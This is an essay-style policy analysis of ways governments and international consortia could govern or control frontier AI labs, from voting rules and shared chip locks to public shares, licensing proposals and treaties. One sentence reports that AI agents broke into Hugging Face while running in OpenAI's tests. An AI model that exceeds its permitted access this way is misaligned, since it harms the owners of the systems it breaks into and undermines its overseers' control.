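CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, is a popular model because states already share expensive research there. Each of its 25 member states has one vote on its council, and richer members pay more. In *Building CERN for AI* (2025), the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposed a similar laboratory for trustworthy AI, with European Union countries at its core and partners such as Britain and Canada. Such a lab could help Europe catch up, but it would not take over OpenAI or Anthropic or require either company to slow down.

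CERN is a poor model for an internationally owned AI lab because such a lab would need to keep some of its work secret. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. If a consortium published the weights of a model able to attack power grids, any criminal with enough chips could use it. CERN also spends far less than a frontier lab, with a total budget of a little over a billion Swiss francs a year.

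The multi-sovereign design combines a consortium with the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. An international organization would hold most of the world's frontier chips at a few sites, but each member state would also have its own means of monitoring the work and helping to shut it down. The organization could act against a cheating state, and the states could act against an organization that tried to dominate them. The borrowed model is the European Coal and Steel Community of 1952, whose nine-member High Authority could give binding orders to coal and steel companies by majority vote. (The High Authority did not own the mines or the steelworks.)

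With so many off-switches, a false alarm or a political quarrel could stop safe work. A member could also threaten to use its switch unless it got something unrelated, such as a trade deal. And the design needs the United States and China to put most of their frontier chips under shared control, which neither is close to accepting. Its supporters want Europe to press both countries by announcing in advance which AI projects it would act against, which could easily start the kind of crisis the design is supposed to prevent.

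The closest existing organization to a secretive AI consortium may be Urenco, which enriches uranium. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop the technology together, and the three governments still supervise the company jointly. It has supplied power stations for decades, so a few friendly states can evidently own a dangerous technology together. But in the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor, copied centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, where they helped the country build a nuclear bomb. More partners bring more staff and suppliers who could steal the technology.

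### How one member can decide or block

Suppose five countries form a consortium and divide 100 votes according to what each contributes. In this invented example, the United States gets 46 votes, Japan 18, Britain 14, the Netherlands 12 and Canada 10.

| Votes needed to pass a proposal | What the United States needs to pass one | Can the United States block one alone? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | Any one partner | No, but the other four must all unite against it |
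| At least two-thirds | Any two partners | Yes, since the others have only 54 votes |
| At least 85 | Japan and two of the other three | Yes, and so can Japan |

Under the first rule, a country's influence differs a lot from its number of votes. Sixteen combinations of countries can pass a proposal. The United States is essential to 14 of them, meaning that the proposal would fail if it changed sides. Japan is essential to two, its pair with the United States and the group of all four partners. Canada is also essential to two, so it has as much influence as Japan, although it has 10 votes to Japan's 18. The United States has seven times as much influence as either.

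If the United States had 55 votes, it could decide everything alone under the first rule. Raising the threshold to two-thirds would stop that but leave it with a veto, because a member can block any proposal that the other members have too few votes to pass. A member with more than half the votes can therefore block proposals under any threshold, and the founders can only choose whether it can also decide alone.

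The International Monetary Fund shows how small a blocking share can be. Its most important decisions need 85 percent of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5 percent, so it can block any of them alone.

What happens when a vote fails also matters for an AI project. Suppose the two-thirds rule applies and the United States wants to train a new model while its four partners do not. The United States loses if the project needs a vote to start training, but wins if training goes ahead unless members vote to stop it, because its partners' 54 votes are too few. A cautious consortium should therefore require a large majority to start a dangerous run and let a small minority stop one. For example, the five countries might let any two members halt a run for 30 days while experts look at the evidence. Members could abuse this power to slow the project, so the leading state would probably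 resist it.

### Why the leading state would join

A country that expects to win the AI race has little reason to share the technology, so a consortium would have to offer the United States something it could not get by going ahead alone.

Safety is one possible reason for the United States to join a consortium. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that American leaders thought a race carried a 20 percent chance of disaster and that they had an 80 percent chance of winning if there was no disaster. If they count winning as 1 and losing or disaster as 0, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If a consortium would cut the chance of disaster to 5 percent and give the United States a share v of the prize, joining is worth 0.95v. Joining is then better if v is more than about 0.67, so the United States could give its partners up to about a third of the prize. If the chance of disaster were 5 percent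 either way, the United States would insist on at least 80 percent of the prize.

The calculation suggests that an offer becomes more attractive to the leading state if its lead shrinks or if a serious accident makes leaders more afraid of the technology. An offer is least attractive to a government that is confident of winning and doubts the danger, which is roughly how the Trump administration described its position to the Security Council.

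American allies could also bargain with what the United States needs, such as Taiwan's chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, while the sensitive nuclear goods that governments control have between six and 59 makers each. If the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea acted together, they could ask for votes in return for chips. But ASML makes the light source for its best machines in San Diego, and Taiwan relies on American protection against China. The allies could hurt the American labs badly, but the United States could retaliate, so the allies could negotiate but not dictate terms.

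Partners also have reason to distrust a promise from the leading state. Eight countries helped pay to develop the F-35 fighter with the United States. In 2019 the United States expelled one of them, Turkey, for buying Russian air-defense missiles, and kept the aircraft Turkey had ordered. Turkey says it had paid $1.4 billion. The United States had a serious security concern, and most of the other partners agreed with it. Still, expulsion would harm an AI partner that had closed its own lab to join the project much more than a country that could buy a different fighter.

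China would probably stay outside any consortium that the United States led. It might respond with a larger project of its own, as it might to a merger of the American labs. If China recruited partners too, fewer neutral countries would be left to inspect both projects.

### What the host state could do

The country hosting the consortium's main computers would control the electricity, the roads and the police. It could take over the site or refuse to let the other members use what they had paid for.

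The country that hosts a jointly owned plant can withhold its output from the other owners, as France did with Iran. In the 1970s Iran lent a billion dollars for a uranium enrichment plant in France, built by a consortium called Eurodif, and acquired an indirect stake of 10 percent that entitled it to some of the uranium. Iran cancelled its orders after the 1979 revolution, and when it later asked for the uranium again, France refused. The two governments settled their financial dispute in 1991, but Iran never received its share of the uranium. France may well have kept nuclear fuel from a dangerous government, but it could do so only because the plant was in France.

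Egypt went further in July 1956, when it nationalized the company that ran the Suez Canal. The company, owned mostly by British and French shareholders, had the right to run the canal until 1968. Most of its foreign pilots walked out in September, but Egypt found replacements and kept the ships moving. Britain, France and Israel then invaded but withdrew under American and UN pressure. Egypt kept the canal and later compensated the shareholders.

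A host that seized an AI site would have some of the same advantages. It could run the finished models without most of the foreign staff, and the other members might not be willing to go to war. Building the next model would be harder, but the host might not need one if the current model already gave it a decisive military advantage.

International law would forbid a host country from seizing a lab owned by the UN. A 1946 convention protects UN property from confiscation wherever it is, and the United States has been a party to it since 1970. Members of a consortium could write the same protection into their treaty. A treaty would not stop a government willing to risk war over superintelligence, but it would make a seizure harder to defend as lawful, and some of the host's officials might refuse to take part.

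Physical and technical measures would give stronger protection. Members could divide the chips among several countries, as Urenco does with its enrichment plants, so that no host could seize all of them. But each site would need its own guards, and training one model across distant sites is slower than training it in one place.

Members could also encrypt the stored weights and divide the key. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a key among five holders so that any three can rebuild it and any two learn nothing. The host could then steal the files but not read them. The weights would still be vulnerable while the model is running, because the chips have to work on decrypted weights. Some chips keep them in a protected area, but in 2025 researchers extracted secrets from protected areas in Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed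 physical access to the machines, which a host government would have.

Finally, each chip could require regular permission from several members and stop working without it. A host that seized the building could then use the chips only until the current permission ran out, perhaps in a few days, unless its engineers could disable the lock. But the same lock would let other members shut down a project that the host was running properly. The members would also have to trust whoever designed the chips, which at present would usually mean an American company. If the site were also in the United States, the other members would be relying on American chips to protect them from the American government.

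## Could the public gain control without taking over the labs?

The public could gain the power to stop a dangerous model without owning the company that built it, but only if Congress passed a law. Shares would bring the public mostly money, with little control, unless it held about half of them. The accord the labs signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. A full transfer would let officials decide what a lab builds, which neither a law nor a half share would do.

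### What a share of a lab can decide

Bernie Sanders's bill would fill its public fund through a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, paid in shares instead of cash. The government could use the fund's votes and an equal number of board seats to block decisions it considered harmful, according to *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026).

At the valuations of late 2026, half of OpenAI and Anthropic would be worth about $1.5 trillion. The government would pay nothing for it, so the owners would probably argue in court that the tax was really a compulsory purchase without compensation.

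OpenAI has reportedly discussed a much smaller government stake of 5 percent, which would be worth about $62 billion at its target valuation, or roughly $180 for each American. Altman privately suggested a government stake to officials well before Sanders announced his bill, and in April he proposed a public wealth fund, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*.

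| Stake | What the holder could decide | What the holder could not decide |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent, without votes | When to sell, and whether to sue over the company's public purpose | Who runs the company |
| 5 percent, with votes | The result of a close shareholder vote | Anything that most other shareholders oppose |
| 50 percent, with half the board seats | Which proposals to block | Any change that the other half opposes |
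| More than 50 percent, with the right to choose the board | Who runs the company, and through them what it trains and releases | Whether the staff stay |

A shareholder with 5 percent could sue because that stake exceeds the 2 percent minimum that Delaware sets for public benefit corporations. Voting rights would add little influence at OpenAI, where the foundation appoints the directors.

Because a tied vote fails, public directors with half the board's votes could block a training run that needed the board's approval, but they could not stop one that executives had already started on their own authority. Sanders's bill would be a much better safety measure if it required a majority of the board to approve every large training run.

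The bill would give the public more say than it has now, with Congress's authorization. How much more would depend on who cast the fund's votes. If the president appointed the fund's managers, they would cast half the votes in several competing labs and answer to one person.

### The government's existing shares

The federal government acquired stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, by the Cato Institute's count. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* describes several of them, including about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, for which the government promised up to $8.9 billion. Intel's agreement gives the government no board seat and commits it to vote with the board on most matters. The government has more control over U.S. Steel than over Intel, because its single golden share in U.S. Steel lets it veto some decisions.

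A golden share in a lab could give the government a veto over training runs and releases. That would do more for safety than an ordinary 5 percent stake, but the government would have to negotiate a golden share with every lab. A law could create the same veto for all of them at once.

A government may still use political pressure when it acquires shares in a company. In August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign. Later that month he announced that the company had agreed to give the government a stake.

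Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that the government should be a neutral referee between companies, but may favor those it owns over their competitors. He also points out that Congress authorized the bank rescues of 2008 but did not approve Trump's purchases. Sanders's plan would at least avoid that second problem. But Gioino notes that critics also object that Norway and Alaska built their public funds from resources they already owned, not from shares taken from private companies.

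DeHaven's concern is serious, though the government already has some financial interest in every profitable company. Its 21 percent tax on corporate profits resembles a nonvoting share. Owning half of Anthropic would make the conflict much worse. If regulators forced a delay that cut the company's value by 10 percent, the public fund would lose about $90 billion. Removing the fund's votes would not help, because the conflict comes from its financial stake. Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal to tax AI would raise money for the public without making the government a shareholder.

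In June Trump welcomed the idea of public stakes in the labs. The latest White House comment was more cautious, though it concerned the chipmaker Nvidia. After a report that Trump was considering a stake in the company, the White House referred CBS News to a 23 November interview in which he said he would have "loved" to take one but worried about legal problems, such as accusations of insider trading. Trump personally owns Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars, which the White House says outside institutions manage for him. DeHaven expects the new Democratic Congress to investigate the government's stakes.

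### A legal power to stop training

The proposals Amodei published in June would treat frontier models somewhat like aircraft. A government agency or a government-authorized private evaluator would test every model above a threshold of computing power, and the government could then block or reverse its release. Amodei thinks this is the right approach for now, but that the most powerful systems may soon need the stricter rules that apply to nuclear materials.

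On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO proposed that the government also be able to stop companies from training models or using them internally (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). This is a big improvement on only checking models before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in OpenAI's own tests, so such a check would have come too late.

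He also proposes that companies assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and that they report serious incidents. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic already does. Regulators could also block further training if capabilities passed certain limits without matching progress on safety, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). That last rule would be very hard to write because there is no agreed way to measure progress on safety.

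Amodei also suggests that labs should wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so a 90-day wait starting at the earlier release would have prevented OpenAI from using GPT-6 Astra to develop GPT-6.2 Astra. But the rule would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a lab could try to avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

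A law like this could be much more legitimate than the June export-control letter, which the government did not publish. Amodei wants a defined procedure for every decision to block a model, to prevent arbitrary or secret judgments. States could pass stricter rules than the federal ones, and people harmed by a model could still sue a company that had followed every rule.

Anthropic's June framework would cover only a few companies. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and meet a second condition, such as earning more than $500 million from AI. Much of Sacks's complaint that fixed costs would burden small developers therefore doesn't apply to it.

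The regulator would also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes another framework, under which the Commerce Department's AI testing center would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If the center missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. If five labs each released a frontier model every two months and each test took one team 30 days, the center would need at least three teams working year-round to keep up. If the law instead kept each model off the market until its test was finished, understaffing would delay companies rather than let untested models through.

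*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says that few people outside Anthropic welcomed Amodei's November plan. Some critics think it is too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who sponsors the House bill to ban superintelligence, responded that AI too powerful for people to control should be illegal (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). Stanton interviewed two professors who disagreed about the plan's chances. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now work with Democrats.

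A regulator with these powers could pause all the American labs at the same time, which is one of the main safety benefits supporters expect from a national project. But it could only refuse what companies proposed. It could not make them build a model for public hospitals or move their best researchers to safety work, and it would have no power over labs abroad.

### A standards body or an international forum

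In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an AI watchdog modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers. FINRA is a private organization that the industry pays for and a federal agency supervises. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that labs would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved reliable, every frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The watchdog could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown.

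Industry funding would let the body pay for experts a government agency could not afford, but it would also give companies a way to influence the people judging them. Hassabis proposes a board with an independent majority to limit that influence. His rules would also apply to foreign and open models. The body could stop an American company from selling a dangerous open model, but it could not delete copies people had already downloaded.

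Sam Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States. It would set standards and assess risks, and countries and companies that followed its rules would get access to the technology. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) notes that he left open how to enforce the rules, and that inspectors cannot examine a model as easily as an aircraft.

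The forum would persuade countries to obey mainly by promising them access. That promise would work well on a country that badly wanted the best American models, but less well on one that was satisfied with free Chinese ones. It would also do little to restrain the American labs, which already have the technology. The forum would have more legitimacy than a purely American regulator because it would give some foreign governments a voice. But the Trump administration rejected global governance of AI at the Security Council in September, so it would have to change its mind before it could lead such a forum.

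| Proposal | Could it block a release? | Could it block training? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | Yes | No |
| Amodei, November | Yes | Yes |
| Hassabis | Yes, once testing was compulsory | Perhaps, through a coordinated slowdown |
| Altman | Only if members gave it that power | Only if members gave it that power |
| White House accord | No | No |

### The White House accord since September

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) and other news reports describe four layers of control in the accord of 29 September. Each company monitors its models during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives their reports and makes sure that problems get fixed. However, the accord has no government-appointed auditor and no common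 testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company can therefore choose its own auditors and agree with them on how to conduct the audit.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. It would consult consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October.

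Members of the task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on dates. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for internal controls. The companies committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors could therefore start work a month before the minimum standards exist.

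This is some progress for two months' work, but none of it lets an outsider stop a model. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability of an identifiable person to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, stop the system and reverse what it has done. That person must also have something to lose by failing to act. The accord should help people detect problems and challenge decisions, but the company still decides whether to stop a model.

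Rosenbacke and colleagues are more hopeful about starting small. They examined 50 older safeguards, such as referees in sport and trading halts on stock exchanges, and found that nearly all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. They want labs to start by publishing the names of the people who can stop a system. A contract would then give an outsider the power to stop it, and a law would make the arrangement permanent. The accord could develop in the same way, as long as the companies do not use it to argue against a law.

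### Bostrom's open global investment model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would leave AGI in private hands but let people everywhere buy shares in the companies developing it. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes one or more companies that develop AGI under government regulation. Foreign governments could also invest, even rivals such as China, perhaps up to a limit of 20 percent for any one country. The host government could still block a product or halt development until the company met its safety standards. But it would promise not to nationalize the company or impose special punitive taxes on it, and the company would spread its data centers across several countries to make a seizure harder.

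Bostrom thinks property laws may survive the arrival of AGI better than an institution that governments design for it. Powerful people who owned shares would want to defend those laws, and rival states that could share the profits might be less eager to race. His model is also close to what already exists, so it would need much less political agreement than a UN project. Existing arrangements have moved closer to his model since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026.

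Bostrom also argues that nationalization would be less fair to the world as a whole. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal amount and 1 if one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2 percent of the world's population, shared a nationalized project equally and nobody else had any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for stock ownership worldwide is between 0.90 and 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

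The comparison works better for money than for power. Bostrom suggests several classes of shares, with, say, 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, and says the founders might hold those with 1,000. Suppose that out of every 1,000 shares, 900 have one vote, 99 have 10 and one has 1,000. That single share would carry 35 percent of the votes, more than the 900 ordinary shares together. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrations and that votes should ideally be widely spread, but founders would have little reason to spread them. In a presidential election, by contrast, an American voter has the same vote as the founder of a lab.

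Another objection is that the model rewards early owners. Anthropic sold only about 5 percent of its fully diluted shares to the public, at a price that already reflected the enormous profits investors expected, so new buyers will do especially well only if the company beats those expectations. The founders, staff and early investors have already made most of the gains, and people with no savings cannot buy shares.

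Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but says they would probably have even less under an American national project. Charities and governments could buy shares for them, and taxes on the profits would pay for public services. This is a reasonable argument against nationalization by one country. It is weaker against a consortium that gave poor countries votes without making them buy shares, although Bostrom doubts that the powerful would ever agree to one.

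The model adds little to safety by itself, because it relies on the same regulation that Amodei and Hassabis want. It could also make it harder for a government to act if a lab became more powerful than its regulators, because the government would have promised never to nationalize the lab or tax it heavily.

### A treaty that limits everyone

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, have drafted a treaty that would not transfer any lab's technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit AI training and ban research likely to bring superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI that was safe.

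Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations, and inspectors would monitor runs above 10^22. The 10^24 limit is a tenth of the threshold in Anthropic's framework and far below the computing power used to train today's frontier models. To enforce it, governments would track AI chips and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them at full speed would take about two years to reach the limit, which makes a small hidden cluster of little use for breaking it.

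If it worked, the treaty would reduce the danger of a race more than transferring any single lab could, because Chinese and American developers would stop together. But neither government was close to accepting such an agreement in late 2026, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it does not yet exist. They also admit that progress in AI could make their plan less effective. Better training methods would let developers do more with the same number of operations, so the limits would have to keep falling.

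The treaty's legitimacy would depend on how many countries joined and on what members did about those that refused. The treaty would give the public a say over whether to build superintelligence at all, but the labs would keep their existing models and decide how to run them, within ordinary law.

### When partial controls add up

In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), the research group Convergence Analysis argued that the US government was unlikely to buy the AI labs outright. It expected officials to combine smaller powers, adding more as AI became more important to national security. By the end of 2026, the government had influenced many of the industry's most important decisions.

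| Decision | What the government did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Whether to offer a model | Restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 so tightly that Anthropic disabled them |
| Who gets access first | Got OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners it had approved |
| How the military uses a model | Excluded Claude after Anthropic kept two limits on its use |
| Who runs a company | Pressed Nvidia's board to bring back its chief executive |
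| How companies check their models | Agreed with the labs on auditors and board committees |
| What to train | Left this to the companies |

The labs still decided what to train and who would do the work, so the government had not taken them over. But Congress did not vote on any of these interventions, and some did not require an order. According to Axios, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 partly to avoid what had just happened to Anthropic. A company that gives in before officials issue an order has nothing to challenge in court, and the public may never learn what officials asked for.

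If officials also gained control over training, perhaps by making permission for a release depend on it, they would have most of an owner's power without buying anything. That could be worse for legitimacy than an open nationalization, which would require Congress to pass a law, set a price and name the people in charge. It might not make AI safer either, because officials working through private requests could ask a lab to remove a safeguard as easily as they could stop a dangerous model.

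Partial controls are much less worrying if different bodies hold them. An independent agency could license models, a court could review its decisions, and a separate fund could hold non-voting shares. In 2026 the president had direct or indirect influence over most of the controls. He appointed the commerce secretary who restricted Anthropic's models and the intelligence director who leads the task force, and he personally lobbied Nvidia's board.

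An open takeover can also be easier to end. President Wilson put the country's telephone and telegraph lines under the Post Office in 1918, and the government returned them to their owners the following year. Informal control has no clear end date, but Congress could require officials to publish every order, stake and agreement involving a frontier lab, and make each one expire after a year unless Congress renewed it.
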